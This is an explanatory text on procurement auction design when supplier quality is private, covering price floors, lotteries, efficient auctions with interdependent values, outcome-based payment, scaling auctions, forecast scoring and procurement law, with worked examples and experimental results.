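Quality may rise steeply with cost among the cheapest firms and then level off. A firm that bids very low may provide poor quality, while one that bids high may just be inefficient. Lopomo, Persico and Villa (2023), in *Optimal Procurement with Quality Concerns*, designed the lowball lottery auction for this situation. It is a second-price auction with a floor price and a reserve price, and a random draw settles ties at the floor.

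Suppose two suppliers have costs that are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 100. A supplier's work is worth three times its cost for costs up to 60, and 180 for any higher cost. The best floor, which is the lowest bid the rules allow, is 73.5, and the best reserve price is 90. A supplier with a cost of 40 bids 73.5. If its rival has a cost of 50, the rival also bids 73.5, and a draw decides which of them wins and receives 73.5. If its rival has a cost of 80 and bids 80, the cheaper supplier wins and receives 80. Neither supplier can gain by bidding differently, so the mechanism keeps the dominant strategies of Vickrey's auction.

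The floor is at the cost where a supplier's virtual surplus equals the average virtual surplus of all cheaper suppliers. Virtual cost is twice the actual cost here, so a supplier with a cost of 70 has a virtual surplus of 180 − 140 = 40. The average among suppliers below the floor is 33, so the buyer would rather hire this supplier than a typical cheaper one and includes it in the lottery. A supplier with a cost of 80 has a virtual surplus of only 20, so the buyer prefers that it lose to any cheaper supplier.

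| Procedure | Buyer's average gain |
|---|---|
| Random supplier at a price of 100 | 26.0 |
| Second-price auction with a reserve price of 90 | 27.0 |
| Random choice among suppliers that accept 80 | 31.2 |
| Auction with a floor of 73.5 and a reserve price of 90 | 31.9 |

In this example, a well-chosen fixed price provides most of the improvement over the ordinary auction, and the remaining price competition between 73.5 and 90 adds little.

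Lopomo and colleagues prove that, under some conditions, their mechanism maximizes any combination of the buyer's gain and the total gain. Zhang explains that the virtual surplus must rise to a single peak and then fall. It does so if each further increase in cost improves quality by less than the one before and the ratio *F*/*f* in the virtual cost formula does not bend downward as cost rises. Many standard distributions satisfy the second requirement.

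Kellogg Insight's *How to Award Contracts When You're Concerned about Quality* (2024), which interviews Persico, describes their estimate of what the mechanism would have achieved in Italian government auctions that went to the lowest bidder. Quality here meant the absence of delays and cost overruns. With the best floor for each auction, the government would have paid somewhat more at the start but saved a few percentage points overall, counting the cost of delays and overruns.

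That saving is modest, and it comes from a model rather than a trial. The estimate covers only problems that appeared in the records, so it could understate the benefit of a floor if cheap contractors also build roads that crack years later. But a buyer that can measure delays could write penalties for them into the contract, and might then have less need for a floor.

Persico also argues that a price floor lets the buyer invite more bidders without letting the very cheapest undercut everyone else. When there is no floor, additional bidders push prices down and discourage good suppliers.

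### Gaps elsewhere in the range of bids

A floor helps only if the problem lies among the cheapest suppliers. In one of Zhang's examples, a machine earns the buyer a steady income until it breaks down, and more expensive machines last longer. A machine that costs *c* is worth 1/(1.33 − *c*), and costs are again equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Raising the cost from 0 to 0.1 adds only about 0.06 to the machine's value, but raising it from 0.9 to 1 adds about 0.70. Competition on price therefore does the most harm among expensive machines.

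With two suppliers, the best rule lets each bid anything up to 0.346 or exactly 1. A supplier whose cost is above 0.346 bids 1, and if both do, a lottery picks the winner. The buyer gains 0.448 on average, compared with 0.413 from a second-price auction and 0.394 from a random choice. No floor price improves on the second-price auction here.

The gap in permitted bids requires a change to the payment rule. If a supplier that bid 0.34 against a rival's bid of 1 were paid 1, a supplier with a cost of 0.5 would bid 0.34 to avoid the lottery. Zhang's rule pays the low bidder only 0.673 in this case. The supplier with a cost of 0.5 would then earn 0.173 by bidding 0.34, so it prefers the lottery, where an even chance of winning at a price of 1 gives it an expected profit of 0.25.

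More generally, Zhang proves that an auction with suitable gaps is best for the buyer whenever the virtual surplus changes direction only a limited number of times. The buyer doesn't need to know each supplier's quality, but it must know how average quality varies with cost to place the gaps correctly. If the buyer applied the floor from the earlier example to these machines, or the gap from this example to the shoddy builders, it would suppress price competition where it is useful.

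A public authority that wants to maximize the total gain may also be unable to afford the best lottery. In another of Zhang's examples with costs between 0 and 1, the work is worth 2.6*c* − 2.85*c*² + 2.25*c*³ when the supplier's cost is *c*. High-cost suppliers create the largest total gains, so the efficient choice is to pick one of the two suppliers at random and pay it 1, but the authority would then lose 0.0875 on average.

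If the authority must break even, Zhang's best mechanism treats all suppliers with costs below 0.287 alike and lets those with costs between 0.287 and 0.4335 compete on price. More expensive suppliers may bid 1, but the authority considers such bids only about 3% of the time. Zhang's formulas imply that the average total gain falls from 0.41 to 0.14. Most of the value in this example comes from expensive suppliers, and hiring them more often would also mean paying high prices to cheap ones.

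### When a bidder's information affects others

The buyer's difficulty is one case of a wider problem, in which one party's information affects the value of the deal to someone else. *Efficient Auctions* (Dasgupta and Maskin, 2000) studies this problem in sales, where an efficient auction gives the object to the bidder who values it most given all the bidders' information.

In one of their examples, two drillers want the right to extract oil from a tract of land, and oil sells for 4 per unit. The first driller has a fixed cost of 1 and a marginal cost of 2. The second has a fixed cost of 2 and a marginal cost of 1. As with the workshop and the factory, the first has the lower total cost when the reserve is small and the second when it is large, so the size of the reserve determines who should drill. But only the first driller has tested the ground, and nobody else can measure the oil, even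 afterwards.

If the reserve is 0.8 units, the first driller would earn 0.6 from it and the second 0.4. If it is 1.5 units, the first would earn 2 and the second 2.5. An efficient auction must therefore give the rights to the first driller when it reports 0.8, and to the second when the first reports 1.5. Suppose the seller also pays the first driller *r* after a report of 0.8 and *R* after a report of 1.5. When the reserve is 1.5, the first driller will report honestly only if *R* is at least 2 + *r*. When it is 0.8, the driller will do so only if *R* is at most 0.6 + *r*. No payments can meet both conditions, so the seller can't make the driller honest in both cases.

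Dasgupta and Maskin trace this to a single-crossing condition that fails here. The condition requires that, whenever two bidders tie for the highest value, good news received by one raises that bidder's value more than the other's. But one more unit of oil adds 2 to the first driller's profit and 3 to the second's, so better news makes the first driller want to win more even though it should win less often.

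If each bidder has only one private signal and the condition holds, an efficient auction exists under mild further assumptions, although Vickrey's original rules may not be enough. Consider three bidders with signals *s*₁, *s*₂ and *s*₃, who value an object at

*v*₁ = *s*₁ + ½*s*₂ + ¼*s*₃,

*v*₂ = *s*₂ + ¼*s*₁ + ½*s*₃,

*v*₃ = *s*₃.

Let *s*₁ and *s*₂ both be 1. The first bidder values the object most if *s*₃ is slightly below 1, and the second does if *s*₃ is slightly above 1. The third bidder should lose in either case, but its information, *s*₃, determines which of the others should win. In an ordinary sealed-bid auction, the first two bidders can't use that information.

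Dasgupta and Maskin let bidders submit formulas instead of numbers. The first bidder doesn't know *s*₂ or *s*₃, but it can work out how its value depends on the others' values, so it bids ⅞*s*₁ + ½*v*₂. The auctioneer then finds values consistent with all the formulas. When *s*₃ is 0.8, the values it finds are 1.7, 1.65 and 0.8, which are the bidders' true values.

The winner pays the lowest value at which it would still have won. For the first bidder, this price is 1.633 when *s*₃ is 0.8, which leaves it a profit of 0.067. When *s*₃ is 1.2, the price would be 1.867, more than its value of 1.8, so it is better off losing. Honest bidding is therefore an equilibrium whatever the distribution of signals, but it is no longer a dominant strategy, because each bidder relies on the others to submit honest formulas.

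### Several signals

With several private signals per bidder, full efficiency is generally impossible. In another of Dasgupta and Maskin's examples, two drillers bid for a tract with an eastern and a western half, and the price of oil is 1. The first driller knows its own cost *c*₁ and the amount of oil in the east, *q*₁. The second knows its cost *c*₂ and the amount in the west, *q*₂. The winner extracts all the oil, so driller *i* values the tract at

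*q*₁ + *q*₂ − *cᵢ*.

The oil is worth the same to both drillers, so the one with the lower cost should win. Suppose the second driller's cost is 0.6. If the first has a cost of 0.2 and has found 1.2 units of oil, it should win. If it has a cost of 1 and has found 2 units, it should lose. In both cases, the oil it has found minus its cost is 1. Each bid would give it the same expected profit in both cases, so it has no reason to bid differently, and an auction can't separate drillers with low costs from those with good news about the oil.

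In the general theorem, a bidder has several signals that are independent of what the others know. Suppose two different sets of signals always give this bidder the same value for the object, but the efficient winner differs between the two sets for some information held by the others. Then no auction is efficient in any equilibrium where bidders behave the same way whenever they face the same decision.

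The auctioneer can still achieve constrained efficiency, the best outcome that respects the bidders' incentives. It can learn the difference between each driller's amount of oil and its cost, and award the tract to the driller with the highest expected value given both drillers' differences. The value of the oil is common to both drillers, so this is the driller with the lower expected cost.

In Dasgupta and Maskin's version, the first driller's cost is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and its oil anywhere between 1 and 2. For the second driller, the ranges are 0 to 2 for cost and 2 to 3 for oil. If the first driller's number is 1, its cost is 0.5 on average. If the second driller has a cost of 0.6 and has found 2.1 units, its number is 1.5, which implies an average cost of 1. The first driller wins because its average cost is lower. This is the right outcome if its actual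 cost is 0.2, but if its actual cost is 1, choosing it wastes 0.4.

Their modified Vickrey auction achieves this constrained optimum if signals are independent across bidders, a single number sums up how each bidder's information affects its own value, and expected values satisfy single crossing and some technical conditions. Single crossing fails in the earlier procurement example because the supplier with a cost of 3 creates a larger gain than the supplier with a cost of 1. That is why the most efficient feasible choice there was a lottery rather than an auction.

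### Private and social trade-offs

In the oil tract example, some differences in what the first driller knows have no effect on its own incentives. Jehiel and Moldovanu show that efficiency can fail even when each of a participant's signals affects its own payoff. Suppose a city must build a depot at site A or site B, and one firm privately knows how suitable each site is. The firm gains 1 per point of suitability at whichever site the city chooses. Residents also gain 1 per point if the city chooses site A, but nothing if it chooses site B.

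Suppose both sites have the same suitability, either 2 or 4. The firm is indifferent between the sites in either case, so it values any offer that trades a greater chance of one site for money the same in both cases. For the firm and the residents together, site A is better by 2 in the first case and by 4 in the second. If other considerations favor site B by 3, the city should choose B in the first case and A in the second. No mechanism can make the right choice in both cases, because the firm has the same incentives in each.

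Their theorem requires each participant to trade off its signals at the same ratio as society does. In the example, the firm's ratio is 1 to 1, while society's is 2 to 1. The ratios match when information affects only its owner's value, as in Vickrey's setting, and when it affects everyone equally. Otherwise, they match only by coincidence. The published version, *Efficient Design with Interdependent Valuations* (2001), calls such cases "nongeneric". When each participant has only one signal, it is enough that ranking the alternatives by how much the signal raises their value gives the same order for the participant and for society. Small changes in the numbers therefore don't usually destroy efficiency. Chung and Ely (2019) note that several later papers on efficient auctions, including their own, still assume a single signal per bidder.

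The impossibility holds even if an outsider covers any deficit, and even if one bidder's information has only a tiny effect on another's value. But when the effect is tiny and an object goes to one of two bidders, ignoring the effect changes the winner only if their values are nearly equal, so the mistake loses little value. In procurement with unverifiable quality, the effect can be large, because the supplier's private trait may determine most of what the work is worth to the buyer.

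Constrained efficiency is also harder to achieve when a participant cares about three or more outcomes, such as which of several contracts it gets. Dasgupta and Maskin can reduce each driller's information to one number because a driller cares only about whether it wins and what it pays. With three or more outcomes, the relevant summary of a participant's information usually depends on the mechanism itself. Jehiel and Moldovanu point out that the probabilities the designer chooses for the outcomes must then fit together in the same way as the slopes of utility in Rochet and Choné's problem.

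Both impossibility theorems assume that participants' signals are independent. If the signals are correlated, a designer can use one participant's report to check another's, and Jehiel and Moldovanu suspect that this makes some efficient mechanisms possible. But they describe the known schemes of this kind as unintuitive, and the schemes may require unlimited payments.

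## Ways to buy services of private quality, and the evidence on them

Lotteries and price floors suit a buyer that pays before it learns how good the work is. Often the buyer learns something about quality later, such as whether a new drainage system keeps the street from flooding in the next storm. If the contract can refer to such an outcome, the buyer can make part of the payment depend on it. Two contractors with equal costs but different quality then expect different profits from the same bid.

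### Paying for results

Suppose a repair is worth 10 to the buyer if it works and nothing if it fails. A supplier can do the job at a cost of 4 and privately knows that it has a 70% chance of success, so its true score is 7 − 4 = 3. Suppliers bid scores, the highest score wins, and the winner receives the value that the buyer actually gets minus the runner-up's score. Against a rival that bids 2, this supplier receives 8 if the repair works and pays the buyer 2 if it fails. Its expected profit is

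0.7 × 8 − 0.3 × 2 − 4 = 1,

which is the difference between its true score and the rival's.

Vickrey's argument applies again, because the supplier's bid affects only whether it wins. A supplier with the same cost but only a 40% chance of success has a true score of 0. If it bid 3 to beat the rival, it would expect to lose 2. The buyer doesn't have to trust the suppliers' claims about their chances or watch them work. If spending another 1 raised the chance of success from 70% to 85%, the winner would expect to receive 1.5 more, so it would spend the money. The impossibility theorems for private quality don't rule this out, since they assume that payments depend only on what participants report.

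In this example, the buyer gains 2 whether or not the repair works. The supplier carries all the risk and makes either a profit of 4 or a loss of 6. A firm with hundreds of such jobs may not mind. A small firm might want an extra 2 on average to accept the risk, and its best bid would then be 1 instead of 3. It would lose to a rival that is certain to deliver work worth 6 at a cost of 4, even though the small firm's repair creates a larger gain on average.

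Firms that can't pay their debts cause worse trouble. Suppose a firm without assets makes a token effort at the repair, which costs it nothing and works one time in 10. If the repair fails, the firm owes the buyer the runner-up's score, but it closes down instead of paying. It therefore profits from winning against any score below 10 and will outbid every serious supplier. If it beats the supplier that bid 3, the buyer gains 3 one time in 10 and nothing otherwise. A large enough deposit would deter such firms but would also exclude sound firms that can't raise the money.

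The contract also needs an outcome that both sides can measure. In the first example, the buyer pays 8 for a success and collects 2 for a failure, so it saves 10 by calling a successful repair a failure. If the payment depends on only part of the value, the winner will neglect the rest. A road builder that earns money for speed but not for durability will choose an improvement in speed worth 1.5 over a stronger surface worth 3, if both cost 1.

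Days of roadwork are easy to count, and California's A+B contracts provide good field evidence. Lewis and Bajari (2011), in *Procurement Contracting With Time Incentives*, found that contractors finished 30–40% faster when the state scored time as well as price. In a working-paper version, Bajari and Lewis put the gain to commuters, after subtracting contractors' costs, at $359 million, or 6.8% of the total contract value. They estimated that the best policy would have achieved $1.52 billion, or 29%. This estimate is less certain because it comes from a model of how contractors would enter and bid under rules that California had not used. The study also covers only completion time, which a contract can specify, so it can't show whether contractors did worse work in ways that nobody measured.

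### Sharing the risk

A buyer can reduce the supplier's risk by paying only part of the realized value, but the auction then gives quality too little weight. Suppose the buyer pays half. The supplier with a 70% chance of success expects to receive 3.5, which is 0.5 less than its cost. A rival that is certain to deliver work worth 4 at a cost of 2 breaks even, so it can make the better offer even though its true score is 2 and the first supplier's is 3.

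This conflict disappears when the uncertainty does not depend on who wins. *Optimal Scaling Auctions* (Hernández-Chanto and Rivera Mora, 2024) studies construction jobs in which nobody knows beforehand how much material the work will take. In a fixed-price auction, the winner bears all the risk. In a scaling auction, firms bid a price per unit for each task, and the buyer compares the bids using estimated quantities. The buyer then pays the winner its unit prices for the quantities the job actually needs.

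Suppose a job has a fixed cost of 40, each load of soil costs 16 to move, and 5 or 15 loads are equally likely. At a fixed price of 200, the firm makes or loses 80. At a unit price of 20 per load, it makes or loses 20. But if the fixed cost is 160 and each load costs 4, the fixed price is safer, because the firm then makes or loses 20 at the fixed price and 80 at the unit price.

Hernández-Chanto and Rivera Mora prove a general version of this for risk-averse firms with private fixed costs and identical unit costs. Unit prices cost the buyer less than a fixed price exactly when unit costs are high enough. A combined format, in which firms may ask for a sum up front as well as a unit price, is better than either. In the example, a firm that asks for 40 up front and 16 per load bears no risk.

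They also report an estimate by Valentin Bolotnyy and Shoshana Vasserman that replacing unit prices with fixed prices in Massachusetts would raise the cost of the median project by 42%, or by 33.5% if the parties could renegotiate afterwards. These figures suggest that firms charge a lot for bearing risk, so a buyer of private quality could pay separately for things the supplier can't control and leave the supplier with only the risk of its own workmanship.

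### Rewarding accurate forecasts

Theories of second-score auctions often assume that the buyer will cancel the contract or impose a very heavy fine if the winner breaks its promise. Papakonstantinou and Bogetoft (2012), in *Multi-dimensional auctions under information asymmetry for costs and qualities*, find this unrealistic because a government that cancels a contract must pay for a new auction and faces public scrutiny for having chosen an incompetent supplier.

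One proposal is to pay the winner in two steps. The winner first receives the usual second-score payment, based on the quality it promised. After delivery, it returns this money and instead receives the value of the quality it delivered minus the runner-up's score. The buyer also deducts a penalty that grows with the gap between promised and delivered quality.

In their example, three firms offer to build a website. The buyer values quality *y* at 50√*y* + 25. The firms offer qualities of 9, 4 and 16 at costs of 72.9, 16 and 224, which gives scores of 102.1, 109 and 1. The firm offering quality 4 wins and, if it keeps its promise, receives 125 − 102.1 = 22.9 in total, for a profit of 6.9. If it had promised quality 5 and delivered 4, their formula would give it 20.7. If it had promised 9 and delivered 4, it would owe the buyer 91.

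The penalty makes the supplier's promise accurate, which is useful to a buyer that has to plan around it. The buyer could choose the right supplier without the penalty, because paying the realized value minus the runner-up's score would already make an honest score the best bid.

A later version, *Multi-dimensional procurement auction under uncertain and asymmetric information* (Papakonstantinou and Bogetoft, 2017), assumes that suppliers don't know their own quality for certain. Each can investigate before bidding, at a cost. To encourage them to do so carefully, the buyer adds a reward for accurate forecasts. Statisticians call such a reward a strictly proper scoring rule, although it scores forecasts rather than offers.

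A simple reward of this kind pays a forecaster who states a probability *r* the amount 1 − (1 − *r*)² if the event happens and 1 − *r*² if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes the chance is 70% expects 0.79 from saying so, but only 0.75 from saying 50% or 90%. To encourage research, the buyer multiplies the reward by

*α* = *c*′(*h*)/*S*′(*h*),

where *h* is the precision the buyer wants, *c* is the cost of research and *S* is the average reward for an honest forecast. At that precision, a little more research costs the supplier exactly as much as it adds to the expected reward. A fixed sum then covers the cost of the research.

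If forecasts are precise enough, an honest winner again expects to earn the difference between its score and the runner-up's. Honesty is now an equilibrium rather than a dominant strategy, so it is a supplier's best choice if the others are honest but may not be otherwise.

The payment can also be very risky for the firm. Suppose the website firm forecasts a quality of 4 with a standard deviation of 1. Under the formulas in the 2017 paper, it receives about 37 in total if the quality is 4.2, but owes the buyer about 41 if the quality is 2. The firm bears the risk of poor quality and the added risk of a poor forecast, so this scheme suits small or cautious firms even less than paying for results alone.

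Papakonstantinou and Bogetoft simulated auctions with 20 suppliers and low research costs. When the buyer required forecasts based on more than about 50 observations, the auction chose the right supplier more than 95% of the time. Only the winner gets its research costs back, so a buyer that demands too much precision may drive suppliers away. Papakonstantinou and Bogetoft suggest consulting the industry before setting the requirement.

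### When suppliers invest before they bid

Bu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Auctions with Contract Design*, study the problem of losers' costs more directly. Their main example is a platform that sells an advertising slot. Advertisers first design their ads, then bid, and the quality of the winning ad becomes known only after users have seen it. The platform, which can't observe the advertisers' effort, runs a second-price auction and pays the winner a fixed reward for each unit of quality.

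Once an advertiser has designed its ad, its dominant strategy is to bid what the slot is worth to it plus the reward it expects. The earlier decision about effort is harder because it depends on the chance of winning. In equilibrium, only advertisers that value the slot highly make the effort.

Suppose a good design costs 1 and raises quality by one unit, which is worth 2 to the platform and at most 0.5 to an advertiser. Without a reward, nobody invests. The following figures come from their formulas for a very large number of bidders.

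| Reward per unit of quality | Average number of bidders who invest | Chance that nobody invests | Platform's extra gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| 1 | 0.41 | 67% | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 40% | 0.58 |
| 3 | 1.25 | 29% | 0.53 |

The platform does best with a reward of 2, which passes on the full value of quality to the winner. Bu and colleagues prove that the best reward approaches this level as the number of bidders grows. The platform can afford this reward because advertisers bid more when they expect a larger one. If the reward is smaller, too few advertisers invest, and if it is larger, too many pay for designs that nobody will see.

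This is consistent with Che's rule, under which quality earns too few points but the best supplier still delivers the efficient quality. With many bidders, the winner is almost certainly close to the best. Bu and colleagues find that with few bidders, the best reward for quality can be lower than its value.

### Past performance and inspections

Sometimes a buyer can recognize good work but can't prove its judgment in court. It can still consider a contractor's past work when awarding the next contract. Suppose a contractor saves 1 by doing a poor job, but the bad mark it receives lowers its expected profit on each of the next five contracts by 0.3. It would lose 1.5 in total, so it is better off doing good work. But a contractor that plans to leave the market doesn't have this incentive, and a newcomer has no record for the buyer to judge.

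Andreyanov and colleagues mention a 2016 study of electricity works in Italy, by Francesco Decarolis and co-authors, which linked price-only auctions to long blackouts. A scoring auction that counted past performance then replaced the price-only auctions.

Bidders pay for such a record whether or not they win, which is why Andreyanov and colleagues find that a buyer may do better by favoring one of two identical firms. The paper describes two ways to do this. The buyer can require a minimum score and pay the favored firm a bonus for exceeding it, or set a ceiling above which scores don't count and charge the favored firm a fee, which the paper calls a kickback. This favoritism is part of an optimal design, not corruption, but an auditor who finds a favored firm and side payments may struggle to tell the two apart.

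Inspections can replace a long memory of contractors' past performance if fines are high enough. Suppose a contractor saves 2 by using cheap materials and inspectors discover this one time in four. The fine must be more than 8 to deter this. A firm that would go bankrupt before paying 8 has less to fear, and paying for results has the same problem.

### Leaving the choice to the buyer

A buyer may know before the award, for instance from reputation, that one supplier is better, but be unable to express this in a formula. Many companies therefore collect price bids and then choose whichever supplier they prefer. *A Comparison of Buyer-Determined and Price-Based Multiattribute Mechanisms* (Engelbrecht-Wiggans, Haruvy and Katok, 2007) examines when a buyer should give up this freedom and commit to accepting the lowest bid.

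Suppose two suppliers each have a cost of 50, and the buyer values one's work at 250 and the other's at 150. If the buyer is free to choose, it gets the better supplier, but that supplier can charge 150 and still match its rival's best offer, so the buyer gains 100. If the buyer commits to the lowest price, competition drives the price down to 50, and the buyer gains 200 or 100, depending on which supplier wins.

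In the model that Engelbrecht-Wiggans and colleagues tested, costs are spread evenly between 0 and 100. A supplier's work is worth its cost plus a random amount between 0 and *γ*, which the buyer and that supplier know but its rivals don't. Their formulas give the following average gains for the buyer.

| Largest quality advantage (*γ*) | Suppliers | Lowest price wins | Buyer chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
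| 100 | 2 | 16.7 | 33.3 |
| 100 | 4 | 30 | 60 |
| 300 | 2 | 116.7 | 100 |
| 300 | 4 | 130 | 180 |

Committing to accept the lowest price is better for the buyer than staying free to choose only when there are few suppliers and quality varies a lot relative to cost. With more suppliers, the best one is likely to face a rival that is nearly as good, so it can charge only a smaller premium for its advantage. In laboratory auctions, the buyer did better with a price-only rule when there were two bidders and with freedom to choose when there were four. The buyer gained less as bidders became more experienced, especially when the buyer was free to choose.

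Rezende, in *Biased Procurement Auctions*, finds that a buyer that can't commit to a rule does best to disclose its preferences fully.

When an official chooses on the buyer's behalf, discretion also creates opportunities for corruption, which, unlike honest mistakes, systematically favors whoever pays. Suppose two offers deserve scores of 3 and 2.5, and an official can raise or lower either score by 1 without anyone noticing. The official can sell the contract to the weaker firm. In a second-score auction, the official can also take a bribe from the stronger firm to lower its rival's score to 1.5, which lets the stronger firm charge 1 more. This second kind of corruption is especially hard to detect because the right firm still wins.

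Negotiation raises similar problems, because talking to two contractors with equal costs does not by itself show whose work is better. It helps if the buyer's engineers can judge the contractors' answers, but the buyer then depends on the engineers' honesty and skill.

### What procurement law requires

Public buyers have less freedom than companies. The European Union's 2014 procurement directive requires them to choose the "most economically advantageous tender". It also lets member states forbid awards based on price alone, according to Albano, Cipollone and colleagues in *Scoring Rules in Experimental Procurement*. Public buyers used the broader standard for 57% of contracts worth more than €150,000 in 2021, according to Camboni and colleagues.

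Like the 2004 rules, the 2014 directive requires buyers that use several criteria to publish the weight of each one in advance. They may state the weights as ranges. If they can't give weights for objective reasons, they must list the criteria in order of importance. The United Kingdom's Procurement Act 2023, which took effect in February 2025, is more flexible. Authorities may give percentages, rank the criteria or describe their relative importance in another way, and they must also explain how they will assess tenders.

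Published weights limit favoritism only if bidders can predict how reviewers will award the points. For example, an authority that announces 60 points for "technical merit" still leaves its reviewers wide discretion.

The 2014 directive also allows a buyer to fix the price and let suppliers compete on quality alone. This format did as well as scoring in the laboratory auctions of Camboni and colleagues. Each format had 72 participants, who played 15 rounds in changing pairs. The figures below are percentages of the largest total gain the two sellers could have created with the buyer.

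| Format | Buyer's gain | Total gain | Loss from choosing the higher-cost seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed price, bids on quality | 66.5 | 83.4 | 1.6 |
| Free choice of price and quality | 62.5 | 82.3 | 6.3 |
| Two possible prices, free choice of quality | 62.0 | 80.5 | 7.1 |
| Two possible qualities, free choice of price | 59.7 | 80.1 | 5.7 |

The fixed-price format ranked last of these four in theory but first, by a small margin, in the laboratory. The result depends on the rule that winners must deliver the quality they offer, so it doesn't apply to quality that nobody can verify.

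People can handle more complicated bids when they have a chance to revise them. *Better, Faster, Cheaper* (Chen-Ritzo, Harrison and colleagues, 2005) tested an ascending auction in which suppliers, who had limited information about the buyer's preferences, competed on price, quality and delivery time. Both the buyer and the suppliers did better than in a price-only auction, though Camboni and colleagues note that the differences were smaller than theory predicted.

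The choice of weights also affects how much bidding mistakes matter. When Albano and colleagues wrote their paper, Italian law required scoring auctions to put a weight of at least 70% on quality. In their experiment, 90 students bid in groups of five. The computer assigned each student a quality level, and higher quality cost more to provide. The strongest bidder, meaning the one with the highest break-even score, won 94 of 99 auctions when quality had a weight of two-thirds, but only 43 of 99 when price had a weight of two-thirds. Break-even scores were calculated separately under each rule, so these counts measure how reliably each rule picks its own strongest bidder, not which weights are best for a buyer.

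Students bid closer to the theoretical prediction when price had the larger weight. But under that rule, high quality earned few points and cost a lot, so bidders' break-even scores were close together. Bidders with qualities of 0.3 and 0.4 had break-even scores of 0.555 and 0.553, so a tiny mistake could change the winner. When quality had the larger weight, the same two bidders' break-even scores were further apart, at 0.428 and 0.477.
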